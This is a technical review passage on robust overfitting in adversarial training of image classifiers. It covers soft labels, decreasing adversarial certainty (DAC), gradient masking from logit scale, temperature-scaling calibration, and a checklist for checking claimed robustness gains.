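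Underconfidence is another warning sign, and it can build up when a model learns from its own softened predictions. Suppose there are ten classes, the nine wrong ones always share their probability equally, and the model fits every label exactly. With ADR's final settings for CIFAR-10, each round of softening would lower the model's confidence and make the next labels softer, until confidence settled at about 0.18, even on images the model classifies correctly.

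Real training does not go that far, because the settings reach these values only at the end, when the learning rate is very small. But Wu, Wang and Chen observed that the ADR model had a higher average loss against hard labels than the plain model despite being more accurate, which is consistent with an effect in the same direction. Mean confidence well below accuracy on held-out clean images would confirm the problem. Lowering the temperature or giving the hard label more weight would correct it.

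Gains that are much larger under PGD than under AutoAttack also call for caution. In Li and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 3.0 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. Self-guided refinement raised it by 5.7 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack. AWP shows a similar difference without changing the labels, so soft labels are not the only possible cause. In all these cases, the AutoAttack figure is the better basis for choosing a method.

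### Soft targets in newer work

Newer work has also used soft targets to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) begins with images near the boundary between classes. These are images that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, but that an attack within 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make it misclassify. Using much weaker attacks, or no attacks, on these images during training barely changed robustness but affected clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

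Images this close to a boundary are probably among those whose attacked versions fit a hard label worst. The experiment suggests that weakening the attack on these images can reduce the mismatch, as can softening their labels.

In a sense, Wang, Ye and colleagues do both, using a smaller, fixed perturbation for boundary images and adding a loss term with soft targets. They make two differently altered copies of an image, for example with different crops, and attack both. The loss term trains the model so that its prediction on a blend of the two attacked copies matches the same blend of its predictions on the copies before the attack. Unlike a hard label, which is the same for every version of the image, this target changes with the blend.

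The full method reportedly balances clean and robust accuracy better than four standard training methods and 14 related ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Because it also changes the strength of the attack, that comparison alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from the soft targets.

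## Training on less certain adversarial examples

Soft labels make a model less certain by changing its targets. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the hard labels and lowered certainty by changing the model's weights. Their method, decreasing adversarial certainty (DAC), is both a remedy for robust overfitting and the most direct test of whether overconfidence causes it. On CIFAR-10, DAC raised robust accuracy at both the best and the final checkpoint, but in a small network most of the decline late in training remained.

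### The two steps

Zhang and colleagues reason that a model trained on attacks against itself becomes very sure of its answers on training adversaries, but not on attacked test images. The training images then no longer resemble what the model meets in testing. DAC tries to narrow this difference. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Attack the images with PGD-10 and compute the adversarial certainty, which measures how far apart the logits are on the attacked images.
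2. Move the weights in the direction that lowers this certainty fastest.
3. Attack the clean images again, using the moved weights.
4. Compute the usual loss on the new attacked images and update the moved weights.

In symbols,

θ′ = θ − β · ∇AC(θ)

θ ← θ′ − η · ∇L(θ′),

where AC is the adversarial certainty, L the robust loss, β the size of the certainty step and η the learning rate. The second step usually pushes certainty up again, because the labels are still hard, but the next batch starts with another reduction.

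DAC resembles adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also moves the weights before computing the gradient. AWP uses images attacked with the original weights and undoes the move afterwards, whereas DAC makes new attacked images and keeps the move. Because of this second attack, DAC with PGD-10 needs about 22 gradient computations per batch instead of 11, which roughly doubles the training time.

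### The cheaper version with a penalty

The cheaper version adds certainty to the loss and takes a single step:

θ ← θ − η · ∇[L(θ) + λ · AC(θ)].

Adding a penalty on certainty to the loss, with weight λ, requires only one attack per batch. When both of DAC's steps are small, DAC is nearly the same as this penalty with λ = β/η, where β is the size of the step that reduces certainty and η is the learning rate. If β stays fixed while η falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the equivalent λ grows a hundredfold, so DAC would penalize certainty most strongly late in training, unlike a penalty with a fixed λ.

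Penalties on large logits are older than DAC. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced "logit squeezing", which penalises the size of the logits to discourage overconfidence. DAC penalises the variance of the logits, which, multiplied by the number of classes, equals the squared length of the logit vector after subtracting its mean. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the softmax output, so the DAC penalty is close to logit squeezing applied to attacked images.

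*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) found that logit squeezing made gradient-based attacks harder without providing real robustness, which is a reason for caution. Combining logit penalties with adversarial training seems to work better. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that the combination can improve robustness, based on tests that included two gradient-free attacks.

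### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs at the standard limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean, best | Clean, final | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.68% | 82.88% | 49.23% | 41.51% | 45.71% | 39.66% |
| DAC | 83.55% | 84.64% | 52.20% | 45.55% | 48.20% | 42.78% |
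| Penalty version | 83.54% | 83.78% | 50.86% | 45.39% | 47.02% | 42.41% |

DAC raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points at the best checkpoint and 3.1 at the final one. Most of the gain under PGD remained under AutoAttack, which is a stricter test, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain it. Clean accuracy also rose, which is unusual for a method that improves robustness.

DAC hardly reduced the late decline in robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell by 6.05 points in the plain run and by 5.42 with DAC. The 0.63-point difference is about the size of its standard error, which would be about 0.6 if any two of these models disagreed on 18% of the 10,000 test images, as Rebuffi and colleagues' snapshots did. DAC's final checkpoint was also 3 points worse than the plain run's best checkpoint, so DAC doesn't replace early stopping.

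Zhang and colleagues conclude that DAC consistently reduces robust overfitting, but their results for other settings are mixed. The values below are in percentage points, measured under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Training objective | Gain from DAC at best checkpoint | Late fall without DAC | Late fall with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 0.90 | 3.07 | 2.56 |
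| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 1.68 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Plain | 1.39 | 6.10 | 3.58 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | TRADES | 1.11 | 4.78 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | MART | 1.92 | 3.11 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Plain | 0.50 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Plain | 1.62 | 2.70 | 3.42 |

The best checkpoint improved in every row. The late drop in robust accuracy shrank by more than half in two rows, barely changed in another and grew in the last. It also grew under an ℓ2 limit, from 0.8 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.6 to 4.4 on CIFAR-100, measured with PGD-20. The method therefore improves the best checkpoint more reliably than it reduces the late drop.

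The penalty version is less reliable. With the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, its best AutoAttack accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 51.9% for plain training, and its clean accuracy at that checkpoint was 9 points lower. Its robust accuracy fell by just 0.75 points late in training, but only because the model never became very robust. In Zhang and colleagues' training curves, the penalty version reached almost as low a certainty as DAC, so low certainty alone does not guarantee DAC's results.

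DAC can also start late, which saves computation. The figures here are robust accuracy under PGD-20 for the ResNet-18.

| DAC starts at | Best | Final | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (plain training) | 49.2% | 41.5% | None |
| Epoch 1 | 52.2% | 45.6% | About 100% |
| Epoch 101 | 50.5% | 45.8% | About 50% |
| Epoch 151 | 49.9% | 45.7% | About 25% |

Using DAC for only the last 50 epochs improved the final checkpoint as much as using it throughout training. The best checkpoint got the full gain only when DAC was used from the beginning, so there is little reason to delay DAC if training will be stopped early. The 0.6-point difference between the best checkpoints in the first and last rows may be chance, because robust accuracy usually peaks well before epoch 151.

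### How far to lower certainty

A model that gives every class the same logit has a certainty of zero and cannot distinguish between classes, so lowering certainty must eventually do harm. To find where the harm begins, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversarially trained model for one more epoch with DAC. They repeated this with values of β from 0.1 to 2.0.

The model's certainty on adversarial training examples kept falling as β increased. Robust test accuracy rose at first, then fell once β exceeded 1.3. Zhang and colleagues explain that lower certainty helps only while the weights stay within a suitable region around their current values. This region has no independent definition, so the trainer has to find its edge by checking robust accuracy on held-out images.

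The rising part of the curve is better evidence for their explanation, because every model in the comparison started from the same point. But β also controls how far the weights move. After the learning-rate cuts, η is 0.01 or 0.001, so a β of 1.3 is at least 130 times larger. A step that large might improve an overfitted model just by disturbing what it has memorised. One control would be to move the weights equally far in a random direction before the extra epoch of training.

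### Variance, entropy and confidence

Certainty can also mean high confidence or low entropy, and the choice affects how strongly the method acts on each image. For an example with ten classes, where one logit is positive and the other nine are zero, the table shows the absolute rate at which each measure changes with the positive logit.

| Positive logit | Confidence | Change in variance | Change in standard deviation | Change in entropy | Change in confidence |
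|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

When the model is almost certain, entropy and confidence barely respond to the logit, so a gradient step that targets either has very little effect. Variance responds most strongly on such images, so it is a better target for reducing extreme certainty, even though it is not the same as confidence.

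One version of the paper defines adversarial certainty with a square root, making it a standard deviation instead of a variance. Both formulas rank the logits of a single image in the same order of certainty, but their gradients differ by a factor of six in the second row. Anyone copying a value of β should first check which formula the code uses.

### The theorem and what it leaves mixed together

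Zhang and colleagues also proved a link between certainty and robustness for a linear classifier with two classes. In their setting, one strong feature usually indicates the correct class, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. The attacker shifts the weak features towards the wrong class but can't change the strong one. A robust classifier therefore relies mostly on the strong feature.

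According to the theorem, taking one gradient step on less certain adversarial examples produces a classifier that is more accurate under a strong test-time attack than taking the step on more certain ones. This holds only within some range.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose the strong feature is right 90% of the time, and each of 100 weak features averages 0.1 towards the correct class, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier initially gives the strong feature 10 times the weight of each weak one. Its accuracy is 62.9% when the test attack shifts every weak feature by 0.15. The table shows the effect of one training step, with a learning rate of 100 to make the changes visible.

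| Shift in training attack | Accuracy on training adversaries | Certainty | Weight of strong feature after the step | Robust test accuracy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 91.0% | 0.104 | 10.3 | 63.9% |
| 0.05 | 87.1% | 0.097 | 10.8 | 65.3% |
| 0.10 | 77.3% | 0.081 | 11.9 | 68.5% |

Robustness rises across the rows as certainty falls, as the theorem predicts. But the rows differ only because the training attack gets stronger. A stronger attack makes the weak features less useful, so the classifier relies more on the strong feature. The theorem therefore can't separate the effect of low certainty from the effect of a strong attack.

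Holding the attack fixed can even reverse the relationship, making the more robust classifier slightly more certain. With the training shift kept at 0.05, raising the strong feature's weight from 10 to 12 increases robust test accuracy from 62.9% to 68.7% and certainty from 0.097 to 0.099.

The proof also uses a different definition of certainty from the one in the experiments. If R is the accuracy on training adversaries, the certainty in the proof is

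(2R² − 2R + 1) / 8.

This formula contains no logits, and multiplying all of the classifier's weights by ten would make its logits ten times as large without changing the formula's value. R is above one half in the theorem's range, so lower certainty means more mistakes on training adversaries. The theorem is therefore about how hard the training attacks are. An extension in which the attacker can also shift the strong feature has the same limitation.

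Attack strength and certainty are linked in real networks as well. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found that adversarial training shrinks the logits, and that stronger attacks shrink them more. When Zhang and colleagues trained with DAC at perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 and tested at 8/255, the best accuracy under PGD-20 was 45.5%, 52.2% and 53.3%. Accuracy then fell by 4.0, 6.7 and 5.4 points late in training, so a stronger attack raised the peak without steadily reducing overfitting. Wei and colleagues also found that robust overfitting was worst around 8/255, although they tested each model at its own training limit.

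The main CIFAR-10 comparison avoids part of this problem because plain training and DAC both used a limit of 8/255. DAC's gains there can't come from a larger limit, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem. DAC's attacks may still have been stronger in practice, since the moved weights may make some training images easier to attack.

### Other remedies also lower certainty

Zhang and colleagues measured adversarial certainty in models trained with AWP and with consistency regularisation, which encourages similar predictions on differently altered copies of an attacked image. Both methods gave lower certainty than plain training at both the best and the final checkpoint, although neither is designed to reduce it.

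This is consistent with the idea that remedies for robust overfitting work by making the model less certain. But Stutz and colleagues' measurements showed that AWP also makes the model fit its training set less closely. A model that misclassifies many more of its attacked training images has had less opportunity to build up large logits on them, so its low certainty may be a side effect of the looser fit.

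The size of the improvements also counts against certainty as the main explanation. On the same ResNet-18, AWP and consistency regularisation removed nearly all of the late-training decline in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, leaving drops of 0.6 and 0.4 points, although they lowered certainty only as a side effect. DAC, which was designed to lower certainty, left most of the decline in place, with a drop of 5.4 points.

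Adding DAC to either method improved results further. With AWP and the plain objective, the best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.3% to 50.0%, and with consistency regularisation it rose from 48.5% to 49.5%. Across both methods and three training objectives, the average gain was 1.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues report that this average is statistically significant, but their test wrongly treats the best and final checkpoints of one run as independent samples. Averaging the two checkpoints and comparing each of the six combinations with its own counterpart also gives a significant result. DAC therefore probably adds something the other two methods lack, even if the addition is small.

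### Does overconfidence cause the decline?

DAC lowered certainty as intended. Every 20 epochs, Zhang and colleagues trained the current model for one more epoch with and without DAC, and certainty was lower with it. Certainty also rose much less between the best and final checkpoints when they used DAC throughout. However, the decline in accuracy shrank by only a tenth in the ResNet-18. It should have shrunk by about the same proportion as the rise in certainty if rising certainty were the main cause of robust overfitting.

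Certainty might still have been high enough to do damage, and stronger interventions have removed more of the decline. After their removal experiments, Yu and colleagues tried a method that keeps all the images but enforces a minimum loss. It raises the loss on images the model finds easy, either by rescaling that loss or by perturbing the weights. They report that both versions eliminated robust overfitting. A minimum loss restricts certainty more firmly than DAC does because it directly limits the probability the model gives the label.

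Another intervention is to leave out training images that the model classifies with high confidence. In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found that the number of adversarial training examples with high-confidence predictions jumped when robust overfitting began, and that leaving these images out reduced the overfitting. They identified the images by the loss on their unattacked versions, because about 90% of the images with the most confident predictions were the same with and without an attack.

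This experiment set a very low threshold for counting an image as "confident". From epoch 100 onwards, the CIFAR-10 version left out every image with a clean loss below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability above 0.22 for the image's label. Robust models classify more than 80% of clean images correctly, so this rule probably removed most of the training set. Training on so few images could prevent memorisation whether or not high confidence is harmful.

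Lin and colleagues' experiment with ordinary training suggests that which images are left out matters more than confidence alone. Leaving out images that the model classified with high confidence only after the learning rate dropped narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.42 points, while leaving out those it already classified with high confidence before the drop widened the gap to 5.57. The differences are small, but they match Yu and colleagues' finding that images learned late cause most of the harm in adversarial training.

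DAC's results are good evidence that discouraging certainty during training can make a model more robust, but much weaker evidence that growing certainty causes the late fall in robust accuracy, because each certainty step also changes what the model has learned and which attacked images it trains on next.

A more decisive experiment would replace DAC's certainty step with a simple rescaling of the last layer, which lowers certainty without changing any predicted class. If training then worked as well as it does with DAC, lower certainty itself would be the likely cause of DAC's benefit. Otherwise, the benefit would have to come from the other changes that the certainty step makes to the weights.

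## Checking that a gain is real

Rescaling a model's logits doesn't change its predictions, so it can't make the model more robust, but it can raise accuracy under PGD because PGD uses the model's probabilities to choose its steps. Soft labels and DAC also change those probabilities, so higher accuracy under PGD isn't enough to show that either method improves robustness.

### How logit scale can weaken an attack

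Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient that PGD follows as

∇L = −(1 − p(y)) · ∇z(y) + Σⱼ p(j) · ∇z(j), summed over the wrong classes j.

The first term lowers the logit of the true class y, and the others raise the logits of the wrong classes. When the model is almost certain of the true class, 1 − p(y) and every p(j) are close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

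Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck. The table shows how the gradient changes when all three logits grow by the same factor.

| Logits | 1 − p(cat) | p(dog) | Terms that survive 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | All |
| 40, 20, 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Only those for dog and truck |
| 400, 200, 100 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷ | None |

A small gradient does not by itself weaken PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, because the attack uses only the sign of each entry. In the second row, however, the computer rounds p(cat) to exactly 1, so the attack no longer pushes the cat logit down. In the third row, rounding makes the whole gradient zero, and the image stays at its random starting point. This is gradient masking, since the perturbations that fooled the original model still fool the rescaled one but PGD can no longer find them.

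Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

Logits can also be too small for the attack to work well. PGD then pushes towards all the wrong classes almost equally instead of mainly towards the nearest one. With logits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, dog gets 52% of the weight on the wrong classes, compared with 73% for logits of 4, 2 and 1.

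This may be what happened with GAIRAT, a training method that gives more weight to images PGD can break in few steps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) multiplied a GAIRAT model's logits by ten during the attack, which lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.8% to 43.9%. Running PGD for 200 steps without rescaling had barely lowered the accuracy. For a plain adversarially trained model, the same multiplication raised the measured accuracy from 46.7% to 52.6%, so an overconfident copy of that model would look 6 points more robust while making the same predictions.

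Late in ordinary adversarial training, logits also grow, and *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) warns that steady weight growth can make the gradient vanish. This growth doesn't seem to distort the usual measurements of robust overfitting. In Zhang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD exceeded AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points at the best checkpoint and only 1.9 points at the final one.

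AutoAttack reduces the dependence on logit scale by using a different loss in one of its attacks:

DLR = −(z(y) − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

This loss is −2/3 for the picture of a cat in every row of the table. AutoAttack combines four attacks: a targeted attack on this loss; a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction; and Square, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test.

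### A suspicious result from high-temperature training

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and divided the logits by a fixed temperature in the training loss. They removed the temperature before attacking the model with 20-step PGD and C&W, another standard attack.

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | C&W accuracy |
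|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

An accuracy of 94% under PGD is suspicious, since the best adversarially trained models reach only about 72% under AutoAttack. A model trained at temperature 30 needs logits 30 times as large to reach the same training loss, and those logits stay large when the temperature is removed. This casts doubt on Xuan and colleagues' argument that the standard softmax leaves the attack's gradients intact.

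Rounding reduces the gradient to zero once the true class leads by about 100. After division by the training temperature, that is a lead of only 3.3 at temperature 30, compared with 10 at temperature 10. This could explain the jump between the second and third rows. The gain appears much smaller under C&W, and even that may be an overestimate, because C&W failed on 19% of images for the ordinary model, while PGD succeeded on all of them.

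### Recalibrating before the attack

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in text classifiers. Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks swap words or characters, using changes in the model's probabilities to select which words to alter.

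They first made an ordinary model overconfident by enlarging its logits, which raised its mean confidence on clean reviews from 97.1% to 99.98%. It then appeared about three times as robust. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Choose a temperature that minimises the cross-entropy on clean held-out reviews.
2. Divide the logits by this temperature and attack the rescaled model.
3. Test the original model on the texts that the attack produces.

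Both versions predict the same class for every input, so any text that fools one also fools the other. The table shows accuracy under PWWS, which swaps words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters.

| Model | PWWS, direct | PWWS, recalibrated | DeepWordBug, direct | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary with enlarged logits | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
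| DDi adversarial training | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| PGD training without it | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

The enlarged logits show that high confidence alone can create the illusion of a robustness gain, and the next two rows show that training can do so by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each weight update. Without it, PGD training gave a much smaller gain, but that gain remained after recalibration.

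Recalibrating on clean text did not work for a model the researchers had made extremely underconfident, so they searched for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often. This lowered accuracy under PWWS from 25.2% to 20.9%. The search is slower because every candidate temperature requires a new attack.

Attacks transferred from another model were less effective than attacks after recalibration. PWWS texts generated against the ordinary model left the DDi model with 50.0% accuracy, compared with 23.1% after recalibration. With a third attack, BAE, the transferred texts were less effective than a direct attack, although recalibration again showed that the model was less robust than it appeared. A transfer attack can reveal gradient masking, but a failed one doesn't rule it out.

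High-temperature training did bring some real robustness in Raina and colleagues' experiments. A model trained at a temperature of 200 and recalibrated before the attack had 31.5% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 21.4% for the same training at a temperature of 1. Xuan and colleagues' image models may have gained something similar, but we can't tell how much from their PGD figures.

### The SVHN comparison

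One of Zhang and colleagues' results shows why robustness claims should be tested with more than PGD. They trained a WideResNet-34 on SVHN with and without DAC. CW here is an attack that usually maximises the difference between the largest wrong logit and the true one, measured as the wrong logit minus the true logit.

| Attack | Plain, final | DAC, final | Gain, final | Plain, best | DAC, best | Gain, best |
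|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.81% | 60.42% | 13.61 | 53.43% | 67.95% | 14.52 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 44.94% | 56.71% | 11.77 | 52.77% | 64.85% | 12.08 |
| CW | 45.76% | 56.98% | 11.22 | 50.43% | 65.09% | 14.66 |
| AutoAttack | 41.71% | 42.33% | 0.62 | 49.50% | 50.42% | 0.92 |

AutoAttack counts an attack as successful only if it finds a permitted perturbation that changes the prediction, so the DAC model's true robust accuracy at the end of training is at most 42.33%. 20-step PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 18 points for the DAC model and at least 5 points for the plain model. The 13.61-point gain measured with PGD is therefore not evidence of a comparable gain in robustness.

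The true gain may not be 0.62 points either, because AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on each model's robust accuracy. The comparison also uses only one training run per model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that Zhang and colleagues repeated, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. If SVHN runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.35 points, so a gain of 0.62 could be due to chance.

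The cause of the discrepancy is also unclear. DAC shrinks the logits, which can make PGD push toward too many classes at once. But moderate rescaling doesn't change the sign of the gradient that CW follows, and CW also showed a gain of 11 points, so logit scale alone is an unlikely explanation. The loss around each image may have become irregular enough that attacks with fixed step sizes get stuck. Running AutoAttack's components separately would help settle this. If Square broke many images that PGD could not, the gradients would be misleading.

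This doesn't refute DAC's results on CIFAR-10, where most of the gain under PGD remained under AutoAttack. On SVHN, the smaller ResNet-18 gained 3.6 points under 20-step PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack at the final checkpoint. But DAC did not reduce robust overfitting in the Wide ResNet, whose AutoAttack accuracy fell late in training by 8.1 points with DAC and 7.8 without it.

### Temperature scaling as a baseline

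A claim of better calibration should instead be checked against temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number after training. The trainer chooses this number, the temperature, to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images and leaves the weights unchanged. Since this takes almost no compute, a new training method should give better calibration than the old model with a well-chosen temperature.

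*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) makes this comparison on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar damage. The ECE was 16.6% for an ordinary model and 10.8% for one adversarially trained with a small perturbation limit of 1/255. Temperature scaling lowered these figures to 11.3% and 6.7%, so most of the advantage of adversarial training remained.

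*Soften to Defend* reports calibration results for self-guided label refinement but does not compare them with plain training after temperature scaling. A suitable temperature might have removed much of the method's advantage over plain training at the final checkpoint.

Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong answer, because the largest logit stays the largest. For the final plain model in *Soften to Defend*, rescaling could lower the mean confidence on a fixed set of attacked images to match the accuracy of about 0.41, but it would recover none of the accuracy lost since the best checkpoint.

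Robust overfitting is therefore not simply overconfidence. If it were, correcting the final model's confidence would remove it. Overconfidence could still cause the decline by changing how the weights are updated, but only an intervention during training can test that.

A new attack on the rescaled model might give a different accuracy, but only because the attack had become better or worse at finding perturbations. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show the same thing for guaranteed robustness under an ℓ2 limit. For a correct prediction, no perturbation shorter than

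margin / (√2 · L)

can change the answer, where the margin is the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class and L limits how fast the logits can change with the image. With a margin of 2 and L equal to 1, the guaranteed distance is 1.41. A temperature of 2 halves both numbers and leaves the distance unchanged.

### Which images to fit the temperature on

The temperature must be fitted on images the model has not trained on. An overfitted model is right far more often on attacked training images than on attacked test images, so a temperature fitted on its training set would leave it far too confident on test images. If the model has already trained on the whole training set, the temperature can be fitted on a separate dataset. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) used CIFAR-10.1 to calibrate CIFAR-10 models for this reason.

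A temperature fitted on clean held-out images may be wrong for attacked ones. Suppose a model has 0.90 confidence and 0.82 accuracy on clean images, and 0.84 confidence and 0.41 accuracy on attacked ones. For simplicity, assume that confidence is the same for all clean images and the same for all attacked images, and that the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. The table shows confidence minus accuracy.

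| Temperature | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | +0.08 | +0.43 |
| 1.18 (matches clean accuracy) | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| 2.10 (matches attacked accuracy) | −0.35 | 0.00 |

The best temperature for clean images leaves most of the overconfidence under attack, while the best one for attacked images makes the model badly underconfident on clean ones. Raina and colleagues' DDi model had the first problem. After recalibration on clean reviews, its mean confidence on clean text was 90%, close to its accuracy of 88%. Under the PWWS attack, its mean confidence was still 88%, but its accuracy was only 23%.

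The fitting set should therefore resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, including the expected share of attacked images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a similar idea to conformal prediction, which returns a set of likely classes instead of one confidence value. Its experiments use attacked data for both calibration and testing.

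Measured calibration also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues' best plain checkpoint was much better calibrated under Square than under PGD-10, so a temperature that removes its overconfidence under PGD-10 would probably make it underconfident under Square.

### A checklist for a claimed improvement

1. Run several attacks on the new model and on the baseline, including PGD, a margin-based attack and AutoAttack. Count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Repeat PGD with the logits multiplied by 0.1 and 10 and after recalibration, and keep the lowest accuracy. If PGD exceeds AutoAttack by much more for the new model than for the baseline, treat the PGD gain as unproven.

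2. Generate adversarial images on the baseline and on at least one other network, then test the new model on them. If they fool it more often than direct attacks do, its gradients are misleading. If they don't, the result is inconclusive.

3. Compare both the best and the final checkpoints, and choose the best ones on held-out images. A method that improves only the final checkpoint may be no better than early stopping, so compare its final checkpoint with the baseline's best one as well.

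4. Report ECE separately for clean images and for each attack, before and after temperature scaling. Add mean confidence minus accuracy, because ECE alone can't show whether underconfidence caused the higher ECE of refined labels under Square.

5. Repeat the training with different random seeds, choosing the checkpoint and temperature afresh each time. If accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation s, the difference between two averages over n runs has a standard error of s · √(2/n). With s at 0.25 points and three runs of each method, that is 0.2 points, so a gain of 0.3 is still uncertain.
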